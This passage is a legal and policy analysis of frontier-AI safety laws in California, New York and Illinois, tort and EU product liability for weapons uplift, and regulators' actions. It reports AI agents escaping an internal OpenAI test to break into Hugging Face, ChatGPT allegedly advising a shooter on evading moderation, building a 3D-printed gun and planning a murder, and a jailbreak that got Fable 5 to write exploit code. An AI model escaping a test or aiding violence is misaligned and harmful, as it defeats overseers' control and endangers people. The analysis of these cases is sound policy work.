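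Most of the law's force comes from requiring a large developer to "comply with" the framework it has written. For example, two companies might each have a model that has crossed the company's own threshold for biological risk. One has promised in its framework not to release such a model until outside experts have attacked its safeguards for 100 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The other has promised safeguards "proportionate to the assessed risk". If experts find a universal jailbreak in each system after 40 hours and both companies release anyway, the attorney general could prove the first company's breach from its framework and test records. To prove the second company's breach, the state would have to show that the safeguards were disproportionate, and the company would answer with its own risk assessment, even though the two companies' safeguards might be equally weak.

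SB 53 gives developers a reason to keep the promises in their safety frameworks. If executives want to release a model on schedule even though this would break the company's framework, the safety team can now tell them that the release would be illegal. Before 2026, it would only have broken a voluntary policy. The legislature found that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, so the main change for them was that breaking one could bring a penalty. That risk could protect money already set aside for safeguards when a competitor's launch puts a company under pressure to hurry.

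SB 53 also gives developers a reason to promise little. If a company has promised "100 hours" of testing, its lawyers might suggest changing that to "extensive testing". SB 53 allows the change without official approval, as long as the company publishes it with a justification. The ban on misleading statements can have a similar effect, because a company that says only that it uses classifiers has much less to defend than one that claims they stop 99% of attacks. Specific promises also make it easier for outsiders to allege a breach, as the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has done against OpenAI.

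Other pressures limit how vague a framework can become. Customers and journalists can compare the old version with the new one, and a company may be embarrassed to publish its reason for weakening a promise. A framework has to address capability thresholds, so the state could argue that one without usable thresholds does not comply. Developers that signed the EU Code must also write measurable risk tiers for the AI Office, though they can publish less than they submit. None of this requires a company to promise a particular level of robustness.

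### The duty of care in SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing or enabling catastrophic harm. The attorney general could have asked whether a safeguard was good enough, regardless of what the developer had promised. In the example above, both companies would have had to explain why it was reasonable to release a model with a known universal jailbreak. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the bill would also have required annual third-party audits and a means of shutting models down. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* says the bill would have made large companies liable for catastrophic harms.

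Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California AI safety bill, in September 2024. In his veto message, he refused to "settle for a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI's capabilities (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). A working group of experts then drew up recommendations. According to Transformer, these mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had just vetoed, but contained no serious discussion of legal liability. SB 53 was based on these recommendations, and the Assembly committee described it as "light-touch". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill was weaker by the time it passed, after lobbying by the technology industry.

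Supporters of the change argued that nobody yet knew enough to regulate more strictly. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom in 2024 that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical". The committee's analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records the critics' view that imposing safeguards too early could stifle innovation. Developers would also find it hard to plan for a duty of reasonable care when no court has applied it to a jailbreak and experts disagree about how to measure robustness. Ziosi and colleagues defend starting with disclosure because it produces evidence for later laws, whereas acting too early risks entrenching policies that do not work.

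Courts have long applied reasonable care to new products without waiting for agreed measurements. The standard can also rise over time. Under SB 1047, once most developers used output classifiers, a company without them would have had more trouble defending that choice, and writing a vaguer policy would not have helped. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the bill could have led to mandatory audits and an obligation to prevent incidents like one in 2026, when AI agents escaped an internal OpenAI test and broke into another company, Hugging Face. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

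The hack is stronger evidence that such risks were not hypothetical than that SB 1047 would have reduced misuse, because the agents escaped during a test and no outside user had jailbroken them. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident, but he wrote the bill, and even if it had covered the incident, it might not have prevented it.

Developers still have a duty of care under ordinary negligence law despite the veto. SB 53 expressly preserves people's rights under other laws, and a breach of it might even serve as evidence of negligence. The vetoed bill would have added a duty of care written specifically for catastrophic risks, which the state could enforce itself.

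### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) went through a similar change after becoming law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The amendment also adopted California's revenue threshold. The final law omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

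The amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* copies California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its weapons clause and its omission of cyberattacks that humans supervise. The two laws differ mainly in how much detail they require and how they are administered.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" each topic | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic |
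| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has grounds to believe, that one occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can seek that penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No |
| Power to add requirements | Officials recommend new definitions to the legislature | A new office can require further reporting or publication |

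The words "in detail" could matter more than the higher penalties. A promise of "proportionate" safeguards may satisfy California, but New York could argue that it does not describe in detail how the developer handles anything. The new office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can also consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks or publish more about safety. Large developers must file a disclosure statement to operate in the state, and they jointly pay the office's running costs, so its budget should depend less on the legislature. But the act also does not set a level of robustness or create a right for victims to sue over a breach.

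Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The act takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start only in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

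An auditor with access to a company's records could find broken promises that no attorney general would hear about. Audits therefore make companies more likely to keep specific promises, but they also make those promises riskier than vague ones such as "extensive testing", which an auditor would struggle to show had been broken. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to form a de facto national standard, since developers offer their models across the country. If so, a company could write one framework that meets the strictest wording in the three laws.

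### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

OpenAI opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 August 2026 OpenAI became the first major developer to call for changes to SB 53, asking California to strengthen it because of the Hugging Face hack. Eleven days earlier, an official from the Office of Emergency Services had told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to disclose it. The attorney general later announced an investigation, and California has also sued OpenAI.

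OpenAI asked for two amendments. The first would require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The second would require developers to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models could not get around internal controls. Both concern a model's behavior inside the company before release. OpenAI did not ask for a minimum level of jailbreak resistance or a duty to report jailbreaks, so the amendments would have done little for misuse safeguards even if California had adopted them in full.

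The request came ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year. On 9 September, OpenAI instead endorsed four other bills that were awaiting Newsom's decision (Forkast, 2026). SB 813 concerned independent assessments of AI risk, AB 1405 set standards for AI auditors, and SB 1119 dealt with child safety. AB 1864, the closest to misuse safeguards, required AI models to follow federal screening standards against biological threats, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. None of these descriptions includes the monitoring duty that OpenAI had requested in August. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still listed better reporting of serious incidents as something California needed to work on.

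OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, calls the company's approach "reverse federalism", in which state laws would become the model for a national law. If a company expects Congress to act eventually, it has an interest in shaping the state laws that Congress might copy, so its support for stricter rules is weak evidence that it wants to spend more on safeguards.

### Federal pre-emption

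By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts, or overrides, it. As of December 2026, no federal statute pre-empts state laws on frontier AI, so the three state laws remain in force. The White House has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress through a December 2025 executive order that relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since then and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). Lawsuits and the loss of funding can still make a state less willing to enforce its law.

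Congress came closest to a deal in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, it would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Bills that Congress has not passed lapse in early January, when Democrats will take control of both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks it could lead to a federal standard.

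The prospect that Congress will pre-empt state laws is more likely to delay spending on state-specific audits and paperwork than on safeguards that serve several markets. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to build a team now for Illinois's audits in 2028. If it thinks there is an even chance that Congress will override the Illinois law first, the team's expected legal benefit falls by half but its cost stays the same, so waiting may be cheaper. An output classifier would keep more of its legal value because the developer can also use it to meet its duties in the EU, which Congress cannot change.

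The prospect of federal preemption could still weaken safeguards indirectly. A safety team can use SB 53 to hold executives to a published promise, but the argument is less persuasive if the executives expect the law to disappear before anyone enforces it. Waiting for a federal law is also a risk, since it might demand more than the states do. The June federal draft would have required audits of the four named companies twice as often as Illinois does.

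## How a damages claim for weapons uplift would run

A claim for damages requires that someone was hurt, whereas a regulator can fine a developer just for a missing document. Suppose a developer's outside testers find a universal jailbreak for biology questions after 40 hours, and the developer releases the model without fixing it. Months later, a man with some laboratory training finds the jailbreak online, uses it to get detailed help over several weeks, and releases a pathogen that kills twelve people. He has no money, so the victims' families sue the developer in a US state court.

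No American court seems to have decided a claim like this. The families would probably start with negligence, a matter of state law that varies across the country. According to Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, they would have to prove a duty of care, a breach of it, a causal link and an injury. The standard of proof is a likelihood above 50%. Breach matters most for spending on safeguards because it depends on the precautions the developer took.

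### Duty

Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care to the people it foreseeably endangers, so the developer's duty would not depend on whether the victims were its customers. The developer would still ask the judge to rule, before a jury heard the case, that it had no duty to protect strangers from a user's crime.

Courts have made exceptions of this kind for ordinary business. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the example of car dealers, who do not have to check whether their customers have valid driving licences. But in 2008 Florida's Supreme Court decided that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. The families would compare the model to the anthrax, and the developer would compare it to a car, since millions of people use the model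 for homework and office work. A jailbreak resembles a theft in that the user takes something the developer meant to withhold.

Ramakrishnan, a leading defender of negligence law, rejects the view that the makers of general-purpose models should not be liable for misuse at all. He attributes that view to the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng. But he leaves open how far their liability should extend, and he does not predict how a judge would rule on this case. He thinks courts may need to narrow the duty in many contexts so that developers do not withhold useful abilities.

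The developer might also claim immunity under Section 230, a federal statute that protects online services from many claims over what their users post. Choi reports substantial doubts that the statute covers chatbots, because the model writes the answers itself.

### Breach and the standard of care

If the judge lets the case go ahead, the jury will compare what the developer did with what a reasonable developer would have done. Choi explains that a reasonable developer would know every commonly used technique but would not be expected to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice. The families' evidence could come mainly from industry custom, published safety frameworks and breaches of statute.

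The most familiar way to show negligence is to compare the developer's conduct with industry custom. If most competitors ran output classifiers and this developer relied on refusal training alone, the difference would count heavily against it. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards, customs and best practices as "strongly probative of negligence".

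Following industry custom helps the developer but does not guarantee that it will win. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none either, but the court still found a breach, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. Learned Hand, who wrote the decision, later expressed this comparison as a formula. A defendant who omits a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm.

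Suppose that limiting detailed biology answers to vetted users would cost $20 million, and that an attack would cause $1 billion of harm. If the limit reduces the chance of an attack by 0.1 percentage points, it prevents $1 million of expected harm, and the developer can reasonably leave it out. If it reduces the chance by 3 percentage points, it prevents $30 million of expected harm, and leaving it out is negligent. Nobody can measure that reduction well, so each side's experts would probably give the jury very different figures.

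Doctors and lawyers are held to a more lenient rule. They meet their duty if they follow an established practice in their field, even one that most of their colleagues reject. Choi thinks this "customary care" standard arguably fits AI better, since methods change quickly and experts disagree. It would make industry custom a much safer defence than it was for the tugboat's owner.

Safety frameworks can help establish the custom. If several leading developers promise to test their classifiers against expert attackers, the families can argue that a reasonable developer does so. A developer's own framework can also count against it. If the developer promised 100 hours of expert attacks and stopped after 40, the families could show the jury the promise and the test log. Courts generally treat a company's own rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but not as the legal standard.

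A vague framework protects a developer less in this lawsuit than under SB 53. The families do not have to show that the developer broke a commitment in its framework, because the jury can compare its safeguards with those of other developers.

If the developer broke a statute meant to protect people from this kind of harm, a court may treat the breach as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. SB 53 does not fit the case very well. Many of its duties concern publishing and reporting, and a late report did not cause the deaths. Twelve deaths are also far below the toll in its definition of catastrophic risk, so the developer could argue that the legislature had larger attacks in mind. The families would have a stronger argument if the developer had broken a promise about testing, because SB 53 requires large developers to keep such promises. Full compliance with SB 53 would help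 the developer, but van der Merwe and colleagues say courts usually treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient.

### A developer that expected the jailbreak

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, doubts that a negligence claim against this developer would succeed. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues that a company that does the standard fine-tuning, adversarial testing and evaluations is unlikely to be liable when someone jailbreaks its model to run a huge scam, probably even if its engineers knew that the guardrails were unlikely to work. He points out that after a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he adds that the families would have to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the deaths, and that current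 law does not count withholding the model as one.

If Weil is right, negligence liability gives a developer a reason to match its competitors' safeguards but very little reason to improve on them. If every developer's classifiers fail after 40 hours, each can argue in its defense that its own were no worse than the others'.

Van der Merwe and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that negligence liability can push companies beyond what regulation requires, because a company that ignores widely followed safety standards is likely to lose in court. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* also treats falling behind leading practice as a source of liability. Ramakrishnan co-wrote both, so they should not count as independent support.

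Van der Merwe and colleagues mainly describe developers that fall below industry custom, while Weil describes one that meets it, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The hard case is a developer that meets the custom and knows the custom is inadequate. The families in the example could name several precautions that would still have allowed a release, such as retraining the classifiers to block the known jailbreak, limiting detailed biology answers to vetted users, or monitoring for accounts that ask suspicious questions over several weeks. Developers already use measures like these, so a jury could fault this developer for leaving them out, even if the judge followed Weil's narrow account of negligence.

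Weil's argument is much stronger if the developer took all these steps and the attacker still succeeded. It is strongest for a model with published weights, because the only effective precaution might have been to keep the weights private.

Ramakrishnan argues that the decision to release a model can itself be negligent. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also points out that California's standard jury instruction defines negligence by what a reasonably careful person would have done, and makes no distinction between doing something carelessly and doing it at all. In the lawsuits he reviewed over dangerous behaviour by models, developers said they had taken reasonable precautions, and he found none that had argued the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

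But the drug case sets a standard that would be difficult for the families to meet, because it is hard to argue that a model that helps millions of people is too harmful for anyone. Ramakrishnan's other examples mostly involve models that misbehave without a determined attacker, such as a chatbot that encourages a child's suicide. A jury may be more forgiving of the developer when a criminal had to defeat its safeguards first.

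The developer's own test results would be some of the families' best evidence, because they show that it knew about the jailbreak. If it had stopped testing after 20 hours, its records would have looked better. Tort law can therefore discourage companies from looking for dangers and disclosing them, which Ramakrishnan considers a serious weakness. Testing too little may also be negligent, but it will be harder to prove what more testing would have found.

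### Factual causation

The families must next show that the deaths would not have happened without the developer's breach. They would probably begin by arguing that the attacker needed the model, and the developer would answer that the attacker had laboratory training, scientific papers and a search engine.

Uplift studies could serve as evidence here. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of those without one of writing a feasible protocol for viral recovery. If success was rare in both groups, they were also roughly 4.7 times as likely to succeed. About one in every 4.7 people who succeeded with the model would then have succeeded without it, so the chance that the model made the difference for any one of them is about 1 − 1/4.7, or 79%. At the low end of the study's confidence interval, 2.8, the chance is 64%. Both figures are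 above the 50% that the families need.

The developer could fairly point out that the study measured written protocols, not finished weapons, and that the man in the example knew more than its participants, so he may have gained less from the model. It could add that the calculation overstates the model's effect if success was common in either group.

Even if the attacker needed a model, the families must connect the deaths to what the developer did wrong. If its mistake was to stop testing after 40 hours, they must show that more testing would have led to a safeguard that would have stopped him. The developer could argue that he would have found another jailbreak or used a competitor's model. This defence becomes stronger as capable models with weak safeguards become easier to get, so one company's poor safeguards can reduce another's liability.

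Weil uses this difficulty as an argument for strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules when strict proof would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. When a company fails to warn of a danger, for example, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a federal appeals court went further and ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. In the example, a jury could use the same reasoning to link a weak biology safeguard to a biological attack. Ramakrishnan expects judges to be most generous about causation when the evidence of breach is strong, so a developer with obviously poor safeguards could be at a disadvantage on both breach and causation.

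How a company releases its model also affects what the families can prove. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep logs of the attacker's conversations. If he ran published weights on his own computer, there may be no record that he used the model. Ramakrishnan points out that this rewards the riskier kind of release, although under negligence the choice to publish could count against the company.

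### The attacker's crime

A deliberate crime by someone else can break the chain of causation between a careless act and an injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a modern trend in which third-party misuse protects the defendant only if it was unforeseeable. A developer whose safety framework has a section on biological weapons would struggle to argue that it could not foresee this use. Choi notes that courts have sometimes treated hijackers as a foreseeable threat, and malicious prompts are a way of hijacking a model.

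Judges still have some freedom, because foreseeability is vague enough to stretch when they want to avoid results they consider unfair. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such lawsuits would be bad for society or hard to manage, and Congress added its own protection in 2005. Weil thinks AI differs from guns in an important way, because developers can build safeguards that block some uses of a model and allow others, whereas nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder. Van der Merwe and colleagues nevertheless expect that states may disagree about AI misuse as much as they have about guns.

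The developer would have less success blaming the model. Choi is unpersuaded by the argument that an AI system was an independent actor that broke the chain of causation, and Ramakrishnan notes that a 2025 California law forbids defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defence.

### Damages

If the families win, they can recover compensation for the deaths. The attacker is also liable but cannot pay. In some states the developer would then owe the full amount. In others it would owe only a share proportional to its fault, so the families could receive very little if the jury assigned most of the blame to the attacker.

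The jury could add punitive damages if it found the developer recklessly indifferent to the danger. Releasing a model with a known universal jailbreak would be much better evidence of recklessness than failing to find one. Ordinary negligence is not enough for punitive damages, and Weil wants to change this. He would let courts award them after a small disaster to reflect the larger one that could have happened, because nobody may be able to collect damages after a catastrophe. This depends on having enough near misses. He calculates that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount if there are 1,000 near misses for each uninsurable catastrophe, but will probably be too weak if there are only ten.

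Damages deter less when the harm exceeds the company's assets and insurance. Judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider full liability unfair. Courts also often reject claims for purely financial losses, so a business that lost a week's sales to a malware attack might recover nothing, even if the developer's safeguards were just as poor as in the biological case.

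Most viable tort claims settle before judgment, and the rest can take years or even decades. A settlement may cost a developer a great deal, but it does not establish how strong the next developer's safeguards have to be.

### Product liability and the safer design

The families could also claim that the model was a defective product. In many states, the test for a design defect is close to negligence. Courts ask whether the product's risks outweighed its benefits, given that the maker could have used a safer design at reasonable cost. The trial would then focus more on the safeguard and less on how the company behaved.

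Published research would help the families show that a safer design was feasible. In Anthropic's tests, its classifiers stopped most attacks while blocking very few harmless questions. If the developer had used no classifiers, the families could present these as the alternative design. If it had used similar ones, the families would need to find a better design that was already practical. The developer could reply that stricter filters would have blocked vaccine researchers and teachers, and the jury would have to weigh those losses against the lives a better filter might have saved.

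Some states apply another test, which is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. This test suits cases in which a chatbot harms its own user, but it is less useful here because the attacker got what he wanted and his victims were not consumers of the product.

The families would first have to persuade the court that a model is a product. A Missouri appeals court has held that the ride-hailing app Lyft is one. A California trial court ruled in 2023 that social media platforms are not, but it let negligence claims against them continue. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida decided in 2025 that a chatbot was a product and allowed the case to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court reviewed the ruling. Product liability also applies only to products that a company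 sells or distributes. Ramakrishnan argues that if someone stole a model's weights and used them for an attack, the victims would have to rely on negligence.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

The families might prefer to claim strict liability, which would avoid the argument about reasonable safeguards. Under this rule, people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers must pay for the harm these cause, however careful they were. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, limits the rule to activities that are not in common usage and that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

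Weil thinks training and releasing frontier models is clearly not common usage, because it takes enormous computing power. He finds it harder to say whether the risk that remains after reasonable care is high enough for strict liability. A developer whose best safeguards experts still bypassed within days would be a useful example for him. Under strict liability, the developer would gain from any extra safeguard that cost less than the harm it prevented, whether or not other companies used it. Weil thinks this would make good use of developers' knowledge of their models' weaknesses, which is better than any judge's or regulator's.

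Courts would have to depart from their usual practice of applying the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, to accept this. Their view has been that selling a gun is not itself the dangerous activity. Ramakrishnan adds that the activity will become harder to call uncommon as more companies build models with dangerous abilities.

His main objection would apply even if a legislature changed the law. A model might teach programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would pay for the theft even though it had done nothing wrong. Because the developer would pay for all the harm but receives only a small part of the benefit when millions of others learn to program, it would have a reason to make the model refuse too much. Limiting the rule to abnormally dangerous abilities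 would help with this example, but he thinks it would be hard to decide which abilities qualify. Planning a whole cyberattack might count, but finding flaws in complex software might not, since defenders need to do that too.

Weil proposes subsidising the benefits separately and making developers pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a model handles a particular request. A company with a large grant for medical research would still save money by refusing any biology question that could lead to a lawsuit. To correct this, the government would have to subsidise individual kinds of answer, which Ramakrishnan considers impractical.

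This objection is weaker for weapons than for programming lessons. Very few people need detailed help growing a dangerous pathogen, and vetted access can serve many of those who do, so the public would lose little if developers became overcautious about giving it. The objection is much stronger for cybersecurity, where the same answer can help a criminal attack a network or an engineer repair it. Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability gives a company less reason to take care once the possible damages exceed its assets, because even excellent safeguards would not protect it in court.

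Some critics think it is too early to rely on tort law of either kind. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that judges without technical expertise could distort AI development and that companies might respond with "accountability theatre", producing paperwork instead of safety. He prefers clear federal rules. Weil replied in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that the federal moratorium on state AI laws then under discussion would have left a "regulatory vacuum".

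A Rhode Island bill pending in June 2025 proposed a compromise. It would have made developers liable for injuries to people who were not using the model, if the model's conduct would have been negligent or intentional in a human. Under this rule, the twelve families could have asked whether a human expert who gave the attacker the same answers would have been at fault, and the number of hours the classifiers held up would have mattered much less.

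### Lawsuits that accuse ChatGPT of assisting violence

The closest real cases involve shootings and a murder. None seems to have produced a ruling on whether a developer is liable for a user's violence.

The largest group of lawsuits concerns a school shooting on 10 February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured dozens. Harrison Dupré counted 30 new lawsuits over the shooting by early September (*OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, 2026). The victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). The province is also suing.

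IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports that OpenAI flagged and banned the shooter's account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence, and that employees discussed telling the police but decided not to. She apparently kept using ChatGPT, since the two sides disagree about how it answered her after an update that autumn. *Mother Jones* has reported that ChatGPT advised her on avoiding OpenAI's moderation and told her how to make a 3D-printed gun. If the plaintiffs can prove this, it would be the part of the case most like weapons uplift.

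OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it does not have the special duty psychotherapists have to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It also says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and that the plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively. In early December, Judge Jacqueline Corley ruled that most of the chat records in the court filings should be public. That ruling does not decide whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty.

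If OpenAI wins on the duty to warn, the families in the biological example could still sue, because they would object to the developer's release of a model with weak safeguards, while the duty to warn concerns what OpenAI failed to tell the police. The refusal figures could matter more in the families' case. A long record of refusals is evidence that the safeguards often worked, but a plaintiff only has to connect one harmful answer to the attack, so a jury would need to know what the model said when it did not refuse.

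Similar arguments have come up over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI argues that it had no way of knowing about the attack in advance and no legal duty to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A widow who alleges that ChatGPT helped the shooter plan the attack has told the court that the First Amendment does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Sutton (2026), in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*, reports another federal lawsuit, against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies. A free speech defence could also come up in a weapons case, since the developer supplied words, not materials.

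In North Carolina, a plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering him, as Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports. This case is closer to the example in that the complaint concerns help with a killing, not just a failure to report one. But if the allegation is true, the model gave that help to someone whose delusions it had encouraged, and the plaintiff may not need to show that a safeguard should have withstood a skilled attack.

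Several US states have also sued OpenAI, alleging, among other things, that it assisted violence. California's suit relies on public nuisance. States do not have to prove their cases in the same way as a bereaved family, so a state's victory might not settle the elements of a private claim.

### European product liability

Victims in Europe may soon have an easier claim than those in the United States. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly includes software and covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. If the attack happened in Lyon and involved a model released after that date, the families would have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the deaths, but not that the developer was careless.

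A product is defective under the directive if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. A crime by someone else does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the defect also contributed to the harm. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its attack tests, and presume a defect if it refuses. They must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the same kind of harm. The families could argue that Article 55 of the AI Act is such a requirement, but courts may not accept this because the article's broad duty to mitigate systemic risks looks different from an ordinary product rule.

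The developer's best reply might be that its model only supplied information. According to the directive's recitals, information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held under the older law that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper defective. The families could answer that they are suing over the classifiers, which are software that did not work as intended.

Companies can also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. A developer could hardly rely on it if its own testers had found the jailbreak. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which could exclude some models with published weights.

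A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people suing for negligence, partly by letting courts presume a causal link in some cases. The EU abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note. Negligence claims against AI developers in Europe therefore still depend on each country's law.

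## What regulators have acted on so far

Between June and November 2026, the US Commerce Department cut off access to two Anthropic models, the AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers, and California sued OpenAI. Only the Commerce Department acted because of a jailbreak. It relied on export controls, which are meant to restrict foreign access to technology and set no standard for safeguards.

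### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

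Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House.

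Anthropic considers the jailbreak minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models. Anthropic also says it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still gets nothing dangerous. It had made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique unlocked only requests within this margin, which were for routine defensive work.

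The government has explained its view in much less detail. It cited national security, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Fortune*). The government does not seem to have published a technical assessment of the jailbreak.

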